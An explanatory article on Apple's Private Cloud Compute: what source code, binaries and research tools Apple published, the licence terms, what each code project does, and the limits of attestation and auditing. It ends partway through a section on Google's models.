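# Apple's published source code for Private Cloud Compute: what it covers and what it shows

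## What Apple published, and on what terms

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is the server system behind Apple Intelligence, the generative AI features on Apple's phones, tablets and computers. Apple announced it on 10 June 2024. Small models on the device handle the lighter requests. When a request needs a larger model, the device encrypts the request and sends it to a PCC node, a server that decrypts it, runs the model and returns the answer. On 24 October 2024 Apple published part of the system's source code on GitHub, in the repository apple/security-pcc, so that outsiders could check Apple's privacy and security claims.

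macOS sends some ordinary tasks to PCC. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) examined the features of macOS 15.4 one at a time. Proofreading, rewriting and image generation stayed on the Mac, while summarising a text, turning it into a list or table, and drafting a smart reply to an email went to PCC. The operating system makes this choice in the background without telling the user, and it has no setting that restricts Apple Intelligence to local models.

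### What Apple promises about the data

A messaging service can use end-to-end encryption because its operator never needs to read the messages. A language model cannot summarise an email that it receives only in encrypted form, so some server has to hold the plain text. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's June 2024 announcement, describes the problems that tend to arise when an ordinary cloud service does this. The provider may promise not to log user data, but outsiders have no way to check. A software update may accidentally start logging it. During an outage, an administrator with emergency access to a live server may copy personal data while trying to back something up.

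Apple's promises for PCC address these worries fairly directly. Apple says a node uses the data only to fulfil the request and deletes it after returning the response. It also says nobody at Apple can read the data, even during processing or with administrative access. An attacker should not be able to single out one user's requests without a broad attack on the whole system. Security researchers must be able to verify all of this, including that the software they inspected is the software running in the data centre.

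To help keep these promises, Apple built PCC nodes without a remote shell (the usual way for an administrator to type commands on a distant machine) or general-purpose logging. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor on Apple's chips, generates new random encryption keys for the node's data volume at every reboot, which makes anything left there unreadable. A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address from Apple.

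The central promise, though, is about software. As Dittmar and colleagues point out, no cryptographic protocol can force a node to delete a request it has already decrypted. Deletion depends on the program the node is running. Anyone who wants to check Apple's promise therefore has to find out which program that is, and then what it does.

### How a device checks a server

PCC has a mechanism for establishing which program is running, and it works before any personal data leaves the device.

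Apple records each software release in a transparency log, a public list from which it cannot remove entries without detection. Each entry contains measurements, which are cryptographic fingerprints of the code that change if the code changes. When a node starts, its hardware allows only code signed by Apple to run. The node then produces an attestation, a statement signed by its hardware that gives the measurements of its software and ties them to the node's public encryption key. The user's device checks the signature and looks for the measurements in the log. If both checks succeed, the device uses the node's public key to encrypt the key that decrypts the request. A node running unlisted software gets no usable key, so it cannot read the request.

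Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, write this kind of rule as a formula. Let $B$ be a server program, $m(B)$ its measurement and $\mathcal{L}$ the log. The device accepts the server when

$$A(B) = \text{VerifyAttestation}(m(B)) \land m(B) \in \mathcal{L}.$$

Both conditions concern the program's identity, not its behaviour. A program that kept a copy of every prompt would pass as easily as one that kept nothing, provided that Apple had entered it in the log. Attestation makes inspection worthwhile because, as long as the underlying hardware and signing keys are sound, Apple cannot show researchers one program and secretly run another. But someone still has to inspect the program, and for that they need a copy of it.

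### The commitment of June 2024

Apple made two different commitments about publishing copies of the software. The firm one was to publish the binary image, the compiled software that the nodes run, for every production release, including the operating system, applications and all relevant executables. Apple promised to do this within 90 days of entering the release in the log, or when the relevant software updates became available, whichever came first.

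Apple adds the log entry first and may publish the software weeks later, so a device can send requests to a release that outside researchers cannot yet download. The entry commits Apple to a particular program from the first day, and researchers can later check the published software against it. But the entry does not show that anyone outside Apple examined the program before it handled personal data.

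Apple's wording was looser for source code. It said it would "periodically" publish "a subset of the security-critical PCC source code", but it gave no schedule or list of components and did not define "security-critical". The source code also has no role in the protocol. A user's device will connect to a node only if the node's measurements are in the log, even if nobody outside Apple has seen its source code. Apple offered the source as an aid to research in addition to the binaries.

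The company also promised research tools and rewards for important findings. It said the images would include unencrypted copies of the Secure Enclave's firmware and the bootloader (the program that starts the machine), a first for any Apple platform.

### The release of 24 October 2024

Apple first gave auditors and a selected group of researchers early access. It then opened the material to everyone, as it announced in *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. Source code was one of four parts of the release, though people often call the whole release "the source code".

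The Security Guide is the technical documentation. It explains how attestation builds on the hardware, how requests reach a node without identifying the user, and how the design should hold up under various attacks. It tells researchers what is supposed to happen, so they can judge everything else against it. Apple has kept extending the guide. A contents list captured in 2026 by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' published terms, includes appendices on the attestation format and the protocol for querying the log, as well as chapters on newer functions such as speech synthesis and the analysis of home security video.

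The binary images are the closest thing outsiders have to the running system. A researcher can download a release, compare it with the measurements in the log and reverse-engineer it. Reverse engineering is slow because compilation turns readable statements into machine instructions, and Apple ships the results without symbols, the names that programmers gave to functions and variables. But the images cover every release and all the code in it, which no one can claim of the published source.

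Researchers run an image with the Virtual Research Environment (VRE), a set of tools that boots PCC node software in a virtual machine on a Mac. At launch it required a Mac with Apple's own chips, at least 16 GB of memory and a developer preview of macOS 15.1. According to Apple, the software above the kernel (the core of the operating system) runs exactly as it does on a real node, while the kernel and the boot process need changes to work in a virtual machine. The VRE also simulates the Secure Enclave. Researchers can send prompts to demonstration models, attach a debugger and alter the software. They can do none of this on a production node, because blocking such access is one of the privacy protections. They therefore observe a release running on their own Mac, and rely on attestation for evidence that Apple's data centres run the same software.

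Apple's README for the source repository, *Private Cloud Compute* (2024), describes the contents as components that "implement security mechanisms and apply privacy policies". They include code for attestation, the client on the user's device, filtering a node's logs, and the VRE itself. The repository was small, at about 1.5 MB in April 2025, and mostly written in Apple's programming language Swift. Apple was still updating it that month, nearly half a year after the release.

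With the source code, a researcher can learn in hours how the programmers meant a component to work, which might take weeks from the binary alone. For example, a researcher checking whether prompts can leak through a node's logs could read in the guide what log data Apple allows to leave the node, then find the filtering rules in the source. They could then boot a release in the VRE, send a prompt containing a distinctive phrase and search the output for it. The source helps them decide where to look and what to try, but they still need to run the test because Apple provides no reproducible build, a way to compile the source and get exactly the binary it shipped.

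Alongside the four parts, Apple extended its bug bounty to PCC. Maximum rewards range from $50,000 for an accidental data disclosure to $1,000,000 for a remote attack that runs arbitrary code with arbitrary privileges.

Apple has continued to treat binaries and source code differently. On 8 June 2026, it announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that some PCC workloads would run on Google Cloud, on machines with NVIDIA and Intel processors. It promised to publish all binaries for that version too, but made no such promise about source code. It also promised research tools, an updated guide and access to live nodes in a research mode through the bounty programme.

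### The licence

Anyone with a web browser can read the repository, but the licence restricts other uses of the code much more than its publication on GitHub might suggest. Apple calls the terms a "limited-use license agreement" and gives their purpose as deeper analysis of PCC. In the README, Apple describes the purpose more narrowly, saying the code is published "for security research and verification purposes only". That passage is under the heading "Contributions" and also directs readers to a separate CONTRIBUTING file.

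The code is not open source in the usual sense, which requires that anyone may use, change and redistribute it for any purpose. The developer Saagar Jha made this point within a day of the release. In a comment reproduced in the blog post *Security Research on Private Cloud Compute* (2024), he linked to the repository's LICENSE file and described the terms as a limited 90-day licence. The 90-day figure comes from Jha, as Apple mentions no time limit in the announcement or the README. The limit he describes, on how long a member of the public may use the source, is separate from the 90-day deadline for publishing binary images that Apple committed to in June 2024.

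Apple's announcement and README also leave open how many copies a researcher may make, whether they may pass them on, and what ends the permission, which are matters for the LICENSE file. For comparison only, Apple's *Corecrypto Internal Use License Agreement*, which covers the company's library of cryptographic routines, addresses all three. The version dated March 2023 runs for 90 days from the download. The user may make a reasonable number of copies and compile and run them inside their own organisation, on machines they own or control, solely to verify that the software is secure and works correctly. They may not redistribute any part of it, directly or indirectly. The rights end automatically if the user breaks a term, and the user must then destroy every copy.

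Corecrypto's clauses bind users of corecrypto, so quoting them can't settle a question about PCC code. The PCC terms may well follow the same template, given the 90 days and the emphasis on verification.

Jha also complained that restrictive terms fit poorly with GitHub's own rules, though he added that he was not a lawyer. Under the version of GitHub's *Terms of Service* in force since April 2026, anyone who makes a repository public agrees that other users may view it and "fork" it, or make their own copy on GitHub. *The copyright license that users grant this service is limited*, Dr_Jeff's entry for a project that annotates terms of service, records an earlier wording that confined such copying to GitHub. The current terms likewise cover use "through the Service" and leave any further rights for the owner to grant in a licence.

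The two sets of terms are therefore mostly compatible. Apple has to tolerate forks on GitHub, of which there were 75 by April 2025, but it does not have to let anyone move the code to another site or put it into a product. The terms could conflict over how long people may keep copies. GitHub's permission has no 90-day limit, and it continues for existing forks after the owner removes the original. If Apple's licence required people to destroy their copies, as the corecrypto licence does after a breach, someone with a fork could have GitHub's permission to keep code that Apple's terms obliged them to delete. Jha's suspicion seems reasonable on that point, though this is more a question about leftover copies than a reason to think the publication itself improper.

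### Quoting, modifying and building on the code

The terms are a modest obstacle for a researcher who only wants to report what the code does. Describing a program is not copying it, and many countries' copyright laws allow short quotations for criticism or research, though reprinting whole files would be harder to justify. Dittmar and colleagues, for example, cite the published source throughout their paper and give a one-line formula for how the code derives one of the system's access credentials.

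Testing a security mechanism often means modifying it, and the bug bounty gives researchers some protection when they do. In the programme's *Terms and Conditions*, Apple agrees not to treat participants as breaching licence clauses that forbid copying, reverse engineering, modifying or making derivative works of its software. The work must be in scope and in good faith, and the researcher must have reported the results responsibly to Apple or intended to. The list of activities does not include redistribution. Someone who patches a component to demonstrate an attack can therefore send the patch to Apple with some confidence, but has no similar assurance about posting the patched component for others to try.

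The limits matter most for anyone who wants to build on the code. A company that put Apple's attestation code into its own private AI service would be well outside "verification purposes only". It could instead study the design and write its own version. Dittmar and colleagues did something similar on a small scale. They learned from the published source how programs on a Mac communicate with the PCC client, then wrote and released their own tool for sending it custom requests.

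Restrictions on redistribution would also make it harder for later researchers to check earlier work. Scientists commonly archive their results together with the exact code they studied. If the PCC licence bars this, as the corecrypto licence would, a reader can repeat an analysis only if the same version is still available in Apple's repository or a fork on GitHub.

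## What the published code does

About a week after the release, 9to5Mac's *Security Bite* column listed nine projects at the top level of the repository. CloudAttestation, Thimble and srd_tools are also highlighted in Apple's announcement, along with splunkloggingd, which 9to5Mac doesn't list and which is probably inside one of the other projects. Some of this code runs on the user's device, some on PCC nodes and some on a researcher's Mac.

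| Project | Where it runs | Promise it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| CloudAttestation | Node and user's device | Outsiders can verify which software handles requests |
| Thimble | User's device | Devices send data only to publicly logged software |
| splunkloggingd | Node | User data does not leak through logs |
| srd_tools | Researcher's Mac | Outsiders can inspect and test the software |
| CloudBoard | Node | The node uses data only to answer the request |
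| CloudMetrics | Probably the node | User data does not leak through measurements |
| CloudRemoteDiagnostics | Probably the node | Administrators cannot reach user data |
| SecurityMonitorLite | Probably the node | Not established |
| darwinOSBits | Probably the node | The node starts up with the right software |
| AppleComputeEnsembler | Probably the node | Not established |

The entries marked "probably" rest partly on the projects' names, because Apple's announcement does not explain those projects.

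### Checking the server: CloudAttestation and Thimble

Apple describes CloudAttestation as the code that constructs and validates a node's attestations. Readers can therefore compare what the node puts into an attestation with what the device requires, which matters because a field the device never checks doesn't protect anyone. They can also check the code against the written specification in the Security Guide's appendix on attestations.

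Some requests involve several nodes. A node can also validate other nodes' attestations on behalf of the user's device, according to the guide's contents list as ConductAtlas captured it in July 2026. If nodes use the same validation code as devices, which seems likely, a mistake in that code would affect both.

Thimble is the part of the system that runs on the user's device. It includes privatecloudcomputed, a daemon (a program that runs in the background) that uses CloudAttestation to enforce the transparency check before the device sends anything. This is probably the published code that matters most to Apple's central promise. If the daemon accepted a failed check, an unlisted server could receive a request it could read, even if the rest of the system worked correctly.

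Thimble also defines TC2DaemonProtocol, the interface that Dittmar and colleagues used for their custom requests. Besides the prompt, each request had to specify a model, an adapter (an add-on that tunes the model for a task), a tokenizer (which splits text into units the model can process), a language, and identifiers for the feature and the individual request. An unusual combination of these details could help someone single out a user, so a privacy reviewer would want to know which of them stay inside the encrypted part of the request.

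### The log filter

Servers often leak data through their logs by accident. For example, a programmer might add a line that logs whatever input caused a crash, which leaves users' text in a file that many engineers can search. Apple therefore applied its June 2024 ban on retaining user data to logging and debugging too. The splunkloggingd daemon filters logs before they leave the node. Splunk is a commercial product for storing and searching logs, so the name presumably refers to where the logs are sent.

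According to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), a security company's account of its work on PCC, logs and metrics leave a node only as fields that Apple has approved in advance. If someone accidentally adds a log message containing a user's prompt, the filter should drop it because nobody has approved it. A filter that removed only known kinds of sensitive data could easily let the message through.

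A field approved in advance can still expose private data. For example, a field meant for error descriptions may usually hold a harmless code but occasionally hold part of someone's email. A reader of splunkloggingd would therefore check what happens to a message that matches no rule and whether any approved field can hold free text. If Apple keeps the list of approved fields in a configuration file outside the published source, the reader may need the binary image to check those fields.

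### The research tools

The srd_tools project contains the tools for running the VRE. Its name probably comes from Apple's Security Research Device programme, which gives researchers specially configured iPhones. 9to5Mac assumed the project was that programme's software.

No user data passes through srd_tools, but researchers depend on it to check everything else. Among other things, the tools verify that the transparency log is consistent, meaning that a newer version still contains everything in the older one. A researcher who runs this test is using Apple's software to check Apple's log, and a bug could falsely reassure them. With the source, they can see exactly what the tool compares, or write their own version and see whether the results agree. They can also see how the VRE sets up its virtual machine, which helps them judge whether something they observe there would also happen on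 a real node.

### CloudBoard

CloudBoard handles users' requests on the node, but Apple's announcement does not mention it. A 9to5Mac column described it as a service for private clipboard operations across devices, said it also appeared to pass requests to OpenAI, and invited readers who knew more to write in. The clipboard description may have been a guess based on the name, since Apple's programmers call the clipboard the "pasteboard".

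Dittmar and colleagues (2026) identify CloudBoard as a daemon on PCC nodes and cite its code for checking the credentials sent with a request. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Too Private to Tell*, analysed the same code and found that this check happens after the node has decrypted the request. The two papers show that the clipboard description is wrong. CloudBoard works close to the most sensitive point in the system, where a user's text first becomes readable on Apple's side.

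The file with this check is in a folder called CloudBoardJobHelperCore. The name suggests that CloudBoard gives individual requests to a separate helper process. That would fit the design Apple described in June 2026 for the Google Cloud version of PCC, in which a dedicated process does the first parsing of each request's network data. Apple says that version reuses many of the original's security patterns. Separating requests this way limits the damage from a malicious one, because an attacker who takes over the helper should find only their own data.

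### The other five projects

Outside descriptions of the remaining projects are thin, and the exact functions of most of them are not established.

CloudMetrics presumably collects measurements such as response times and error counts. Numerical data like this can also reveal who a user is. If the metrics include a prompt's exact length and arrival time, someone who can watch a user's network traffic might be able to link the prompt to that user. It is therefore worth checking how coarsely the code rounds or groups its figures.

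The name CloudRemoteDiagnostics seems to conflict with Apple's promise of no privileged access. In a June 2024 passage that Gruber (2024) reproduced on his blog *Daring Fireball*, Apple says that nodes, besides having no remote shell, cannot enable Developer Mode and lack the tools that debugging requires. It also says it built privacy safeguards into its management tools. Engineers who run thousands of servers need some way to find out why one has failed. A short list of fixed diagnostic commands would be compatible with Apple's statements, but a command that returned part of a program's memory would not. The source should let a reader check which kind the project offers.

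SecurityMonitorLite includes a daemon called securitymonitorlited and a file called ESClient.swift. "ES" is Apple's usual abbreviation for Endpoint Security, a framework that reports events such as program launches to monitoring software. The project therefore probably monitors the node for suspicious activity, but it is unclear what it does with what it detects.

The darwinOSBits project probably contains darwin-init, though this too is an inference from the name. Sentry describes darwin-init as the first program to run on a node after the kernel starts. It fetches the node's configuration, downloads and installs the signed bundles that contain the system software and services, and then restarts the node into its normal state. It does this with full administrative rights, before the services that enforce the node's usual rules are running, so mistakes here can undermine protections that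 work correctly later.

AppleComputeEnsembler may organise several nodes into a group that works on one request, but its function is not established. If it does group nodes this way, it would be relevant to how they check one another's attestations.

### Following one email through the code

When a user opens a long email on a Mac and asks Mail to summarise it, the request goes to PCC. Dittmar and colleagues found that the short automatic previews in the inbox stay on the Mac.

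A daemon called generativeexperiencesd receives the request first, and another, modelmanagerd, decides whether it needs PCC. Neither is among the listed projects. The published code starts at privatecloudcomputed, after macOS has decided to send the email to PCC, so a reader cannot use the source to check which tasks leave the Mac.

The request needs two credentials. A Token Granting Token (TGT) is a longer-lived credential that shows the device may use PCC and is meant not to reveal whose device it is. The device uses it to obtain One-Time Tokens (OTTs), each meant to authorise a single request. The source code of privatecloudcomputed shows that the daemon requests a linked pair of these tokens by calling a function in NetworkServiceProxy, a private Apple framework. From that point, Zhou and colleagues had to use reverse engineering to find out where the Mac stores the tokens.

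Next, privatecloudcomputed validates the node's attestation. The source covers much of this step, so a reader can check which signatures the code verifies, which measurements it looks for in the log, and whether it finishes validation before releasing the key that unlocks the email. Failure handling deserves the closest attention. If the log is temporarily unreachable, for example, the code could refuse the node, try another or accept an older answer, and each choice affects privacy differently. A reader should also look for any setting that turns the check off, perhaps for testing inside Apple, and find out who can change it.

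The encrypted email then travels through the outside relay to the PCC Gateway, an Apple server that checks the OTT but cannot read the message. The gateway forwards it to the node, which decrypts it, and CloudBoard checks the TGT. From here a reader can trace the email's text through CloudBoard's code to see where it goes, whether anything writes it to disk, and what happens to it if the request fails halfway. Finding nothing in CloudBoard that writes the text to disk would be encouraging, but it would not rule out a copy elsewhere, because the text still goes to the software that runs the model.

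The node produces log messages while it works. Suppose CloudBoard logs that a request took two seconds, and also logs an error message that quotes the email's subject line. The reader can find both log statements in CloudBoard's code, then check in splunkloggingd's code how the filter would handle each. The filter might let the timing through but should block the quoted subject. The reader could confirm this by triggering the error in the VRE.

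### Updates since the release

The last push (an upload of changes) with a known date was on 11 April 2025. It appears in a snapshot of Apple's *Private Cloud Compute (PCC)* (2024) taken less than an hour later, so the snapshot can't show whether Apple made changes after that. Dittmar and colleagues cite a specific version of the code that they consulted in February 2026, so the repository was still available then, but the citation doesn't show when Apple had last changed it.

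Apple kept changing the rest of PCC. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), a May entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, records that Apple fixed a flaw in darwin-init in PCC release 5E290.3. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) logged 45 new sentences in the Security Guide on 7 July and another update on 14 August. The July version still had a chapter on source code, which it described as available for "certain security-critical PCC components".

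Apple had promised to publish source code "periodically". It made a first release and an update within six months, which is consistent with that promise, although the April update could have been as large as a new component or as small as a corrected typo. If Apple has published nothing since, the gap is now more than a year and a half, and "periodically" seems to overstate how often it publishes. Readers can check how current the code is by looking for the darwin-init fix. Apple says it improved the program's validation, and if that improvement is missing from the repository, the code there is older than release 5E290.3.

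### What reading the code can establish

A reader of the source code can find out what the programmers intended, and sometimes what they left out. Sentry, for instance, points out that the published function for validating part of a node's start-up configuration is empty. An empty function is easy to overlook in a binary without symbols, but in source code its name shows what it was supposed to do.

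Default settings are also easy to read from the code, but they require more careful interpretation. Zhou and colleagues found that the setting to reject requests with an invalid TGT is off by default. According to the Security Guide, Apple can configure some properties while a node is running. If this setting is one of them, its value in the data centre may differ from the default in the source.

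An experiment by Husain and Nguyen shows why it helps to look inside a program. They built a small imitation of PCC with two photo-processing programs, both entered in its log. Both passed the client's checks and returned identical files for all 27 test photographs. But one of them also kept about 48 KB of data per photograph, from which the researchers could almost perfectly reconstruct the 64-by-64-pixel version it had processed. Comparing the outputs would not have revealed the extra data, but someone reading the source could have found the lines that computed and stored it.

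A reader of the source would still need to know that it matches the program running on the server. Without a reproducible build, they cannot check this by compiling the source. A researcher can disassemble one important function and compare it with the source by hand, but this is slow and verifies only that function. The live service may not behave as the source suggests. Dittmar and colleagues found code in CloudBoard that verifies a TGT's signature, yet the live service accepted TGTs whose signatures they had overwritten with zeros.

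## What stayed closed, and what must be taken on trust

*PCC*, a June 2024 review of Apple's announcement by the security firm Trail of Bits, praised most of the design but described Apple as notoriously secretive and warned that the amount of outside review "will depend on what code is released". Apple has since released a good deal, and outsiders can examine some of the parts it kept back much more closely than others.

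| Part of the system | What outsiders have | How they can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Node's operating system, bootloader and Secure Enclave firmware | Unencrypted binaries | Disassemble them and run them, slightly modified, in the VRE |
| Node's inference software, which runs the models | Binaries | Same, with demonstration models |
| Production models | Answers from the live service | Send requests and study the answers |
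| Most Apple Intelligence software on the user's device | Binaries that come with macOS and iOS | Disassemble them and watch them run |
| Token services and load balancers | Documentation | Observe them from outside |
| Chips and their certified keys | Documentation and audit reports | Rely on Apple and its auditors |

The unencrypted binaries include the iBoot bootloader and sepOS, the Secure Enclave's operating system. Both matter to the privacy promise because iBoot helps control which software can start and the Secure Enclave protects the keys that decrypt requests. Researchers can experiment on the VRE's simulated Secure Enclave, but a fault in the physical chip wouldn't show up there.

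Researchers can inspect the closed software on a user's device by running it on a machine they own. Dittmar and colleagues took a Mac mini and turned off System Integrity Protection, which normally prevents tampering with macOS. They used the Notes app to summarise a text and watched the messages that Apple's daemons exchanged. They later confirmed on a research iPhone that iOS uses the same implementation. The software on both devices uses the PCC protocol, which nobody could have established from the published source alone.

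This kind of work can leave open basic questions that a short stretch of source code would settle, such as where macOS stores the tokens. Zhou and colleagues traced the request for tokens from the closed NetworkServiceProxy framework, where the published code stops, to a daemon of the same name, and then to the keychain, the database where macOS keeps credentials. They concluded that the tokens are in the login keychain, which belongs to a single user. Dittmar and colleagues, who worked mainly on an earlier version of macOS, place them in the system keychain, which all users of a Mac share. Apple may have moved the tokens between versions, or one team may be using the term loosely.

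The services outside the node are harder to study. Apple promised to publish binaries for the software on PCC nodes, but the Token Granting Service, which issues OTTs, runs elsewhere. Apple has not publicly documented how this service validates tokens, so Zhou and colleagues could only observe its behaviour and infer that its checks resemble those on the nodes.

Apple designed PCC so that these services need less trust than the nodes do. They never hold the keys to a request. They issue tokens using blind signatures, which let them sign a token without seeing it, so they shouldn't be able to recognise the token when someone uses it. Some trust is still needed. Dittmar and colleagues note that the outside relay hides a user's internet address only as long as its operator and Apple don't exchange that information. The load balancer proposes the nodes that can receive a request. Apple says the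 load balancer's choices are statistically auditable, which should expose any attempt to steer requests towards compromised nodes. Trail of Bits thought an attacker who controlled both a node and the load balancer could fake the statistics, unless the auditing happened at the network level.

### The inference software and the models

Once a node has decrypted a request, the inference software handles the user's text. Apple said in June 2024 that it had built a new machine learning stack for this, with the control and dispatch layers in Swift. None of the published source projects appears to be the inference engine. But the binary images include all relevant executables, and the VRE can run inference, so researchers can inspect the engine in compiled form.

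The graphics processor (GPU) code may be the hardest part to assess. Trail of Bits expected Apple to write it in Metal, Apple's GPU programming framework, which lacks Swift's protection against memory errors. Earlier in 2024, the firm had disclosed LeftoverLocals, a GPU vulnerability that let an attacker on the same machine listen in on another user's conversation with a language model. Apple's M2 chips were still vulnerable that June. The VRE reaches the Mac's graphics hardware through a virtualisation layer, so a test there could miss a similar flaw on a real node.

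The production models are less accessible than the software around them. Apple offers demonstration models for the VRE, but its commitment to publish software images doesn't mention the production models. Dittmar and colleagues describe the production models and the interface for querying them as not openly accessible, so they built their own tool.

The missing models probably matter less to the promise to delete user data than missing software would. A model is mainly a very large set of numbers, and the software around it controls whether its input or output text is stored. The model matters more when it can use tools, because its output may then determine what information PCC sends to another service. Researchers can inspect the limits that the software places on those tools, but they can't use a demonstration model to find out how the production model would use the tools within those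 limits.

### Matching source code to binaries

A compiler's output depends on more than the source code. The compiler's version and settings, the libraries it uses, and even the time and folder of the build can change the result. For a reproducible build, developers have to fix or remove all these differences. Suppose Apple did this and published the complete source $S$ along with the build procedure $C$. Anyone could then compile the code, measure the result and check that

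$$m(C(S)) \in \mathcal{L},$$

where, as before, $m$ gives a program's measurement and $\mathcal{L}$ is the transparency log. A node that attested to that measurement would be running software built from the source the researcher had read. At present, attestation connects the node to a binary, and nothing equally strong connects the binary to the source.

Outsiders can't build a complete release from the published source, because it is only a subset of the code and relies on Apple's private frameworks. Apple could still offer reproducible builds of individual components. A researcher could then compile CloudBoard, for example, and compare the result with the copy in the binary image.

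Dittmar and colleagues criticise Apple for providing neither reproducible builds nor symbols in its binaries, which means the software that users get could differ from the specification. Without symbols, someone who has read an important function in the source can't search for its name in the binary and has to recognise it from its structure, the text it contains and the functions it calls. The compiler may also have merged it with neighbouring functions.

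Researchers can inspect the binary that actually runs, so arguably they don't need the published source to match it. If Apple left a logging statement out of the published source, the statement would still be in the binary, and a researcher might see its effects in the VRE. A researcher at Sentry has already used the VRE to find a flaw in PCC, and Apple paid him $150,000.

This reply is right about what researchers can do, but it understates the work involved. They have to analyse each new release as a binary, whereas with matching source they could read only the lines that had changed. Researchers can still verify the system without reproducible builds, but fewer are likely to do so, and they are likely to check less of it.

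Some people assumed PCC already had reproducible builds. In a Hacker News discussion of Apple's release, one supporter of the design listed them among the technologies it uses.

### New functions since the source release

PCC has grown considerably since Apple published the source. The Security Guide's contents list, as ConductAtlas captured it in July 2026, has chapters on a multi-turn agent, visual lookup, image generation and analysis of home security camera recordings. The guide now describes PCC running an Apple model that generates images, a task that ran on the Mac in macOS 15.4.

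None of the nine projects 9to5Mac listed in 2024 has a name matching these functions. Apple may have added code to the repository since its last known update in April 2025. If it hasn't, researchers have to study the new functions from their documentation and binaries.

The multi-turn agent's source would be particularly useful to publish. According to the guide's contents list, the agent manages conversations and tool use over a persistent connection, with "bounded cross-request state". A conversation needs some memory of earlier messages, and Apple could provide it without breaking its promise to delete user data after each response, for example by storing an encrypted copy on the user's device. Anyone reading the agent's source could quickly see what data it keeps, where, and when it deletes that data. CloudBoard's code from 2024 doesn't show this, because Apple built the agent later.

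The camera feature creates different risks because PCC has to decode compressed video and images from outside, and attackers often hide malicious data in such files. The guide describes a dedicated worker that decodes them separately from the software that uses the result. The design sounds sensible, but its value depends on how well the separation works, which outsiders can't judge from a contents list.

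Apple has also expanded the research tools. The guide now covers a research variant of the PCC software and shadow tunnelling, which lets a researcher replace PCC applications in the VRE with proxies they control. These additions may partly make up for the missing source, because researchers can use them to create unusual situations and watch how the rest of the system reacts.

### Apple as its own root of trust

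Even with complete source code and reproducible builds, users would still have to trust that an attestation came from a real PCC node. Mike Hearn challenged this assumption in a Hacker News comment that the blog post *Security Research on Private Cloud Compute* also reproduced. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A node's attestation depends on a key that is supposed to exist only inside the node's own hardware.
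2. The user's device can't see where the key is. It relies on a certificate from Apple that says the key belongs to a genuine node.
3. Suppose Apple certified a key that someone had generated on an ordinary computer. Whoever held that key could sign an attestation for any release in the log while running different software.
4. The user's device would find a valid signature and measurements that were in the log. It would then send that computer a request it could decrypt, and nobody could detect the deception remotely.

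Under the acceptance rule, the device would verify the measurement $m(B)$ of an honest program $B$ while the computer ran another program, $B'$, and reading every line of $B$ would not reveal the substitution.

Every attestation system needs a root of trust, but Hearn thinks Apple's case is worse than usual because, when PCC runs on Apple's own hardware, Apple makes the chips, certifies their keys and runs the servers. In conventional confidential computing, one company makes the processor and another runs the servers. The server operator has access to the machines but can't forge the processor maker's certificates, while the processor maker could forge them but has no customer data on those servers to steal. Trail of Bits made a similar point in June 2024, when it said attestation would give users only limited guarantees because Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys".

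Other parts of the design make it harder for a forger to target a particular person. The load balancer isn't supposed to receive anything that identifies the user, and each device encrypts its request for only a small set of nodes. A few false nodes would therefore receive requests from more or less random users. These protections help less against bulk collection, because Apple also controls the load balancer and could send many requests to the false nodes.

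Hearn still thought the safeguards were worth having. Several other commenters discussed whether Apple would risk such a deception. A developer of Sigsum, another transparency log, argued that designs like PCC reduce what users must trust to a short, explicit list and force the operator to lie explicitly. Others pointed out that shareholders could sue Apple over false statements, and that European privacy fines can reach 4% of a company's annual global revenue. One commenter argued that a backdoor in a special version of the chip would be expensive and leave traces in Apple's accounts, though Hearn's attack needs only a false certificate.

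The legal and commercial risks make Apple much less likely to deceive users for profit, but only to the extent that it expects someone to find out. In Hearn's scenario, the evidence would probably have to come from inside the company. The risks also protect users less well against a government that orders Apple to cooperate in secret. Hearn thought that in practice only the US government could force the separate companies in the conventional arrangement to conspire. With PCC, it would have to compel only Apple.

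### What Ernst & Young examined

Apple said in June 2024 that an observer unaffiliated with the company would watch it certify the keys, which is another possible answer to Hearn. Hearn doubted this would be enough, because the observer takes part in a process that Apple controls and would have to be willing to shut down Apple Intelligence if something was wrong.

Apple has since published SOC 3 reports by the accounting firm Ernst & Young. SOC 3 is a standard format in which an auditor gives an opinion on a company's internal controls. Apple had published four of these reports by July 2026, and it issues a new one each quarter covering the previous 12 months. The first covers the year to 31 July 2025, and Ernst & Young signed it on 4 February 2026, more than 15 months after Apple released the source code. The latest covers the year to 30 April 2026, and Ernst & Young signed it on 25 June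 2026.

Both reports cover the "provisioning system", which turns a new server into a trusted PCC node. Apple holds certificate-signing ceremonies that may cover thousands of nodes at a time. People from three separate Apple teams must take part, and they first confirm that they are using an approved version of the software toolkit that automates the ceremony. The toolkit then checks each node's hardware and software, including whether the node's measurements match approved values in the transparency log. A node must pass five checks before an offline certificate authority issues its certificate. Apple also checks that the devices holding the signing keys have issued no certificates outside a ceremony.

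This last control matters to Hearn's argument because his attack requires a false certificate. In both reports, Ernst & Young concluded that the controls had been effective throughout the period and gave "reasonable assurance" that Apple had met its commitments. This is good evidence that a single dishonest employee, or a small group in one team, would struggle to certify a false node, but weaker evidence against deception by Apple as a whole, since Apple commissioned the audit, defined the system under examination and wrote the toolkit.

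In the reports, Ernst & Young also gives no assurance about the performance or integrity of Apple's AI services, or about Apple's wider cybersecurity programme. The scope excludes users' devices. Apple's listed commitments include keeping decrypted user data only as long as a request needs it, but the audit covers how Apple provisions nodes and is not a review of the code that deletes the data. Neither report lists the individual tests or their results.

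Some of Apple's servers are in buildings run by Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC. Ernst & Young did not examine physical security at those companies, which Apple reviews each year using the companies' own audit reports. Both Ernst & Young reports carry a notice that readers outside a few named groups "may not rely on" them. Members of the public can therefore read the auditor's opinion but have no claim against the firm if the opinion is wrong.

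### Google's models and hardware

In January 2026, Google confirmed a multi-year AI collaboration with Apple. Dittmar and colleagues found that PCC used the same model in all their experiments from December 2025 to early March 2026, even though a new model was announced during that period.

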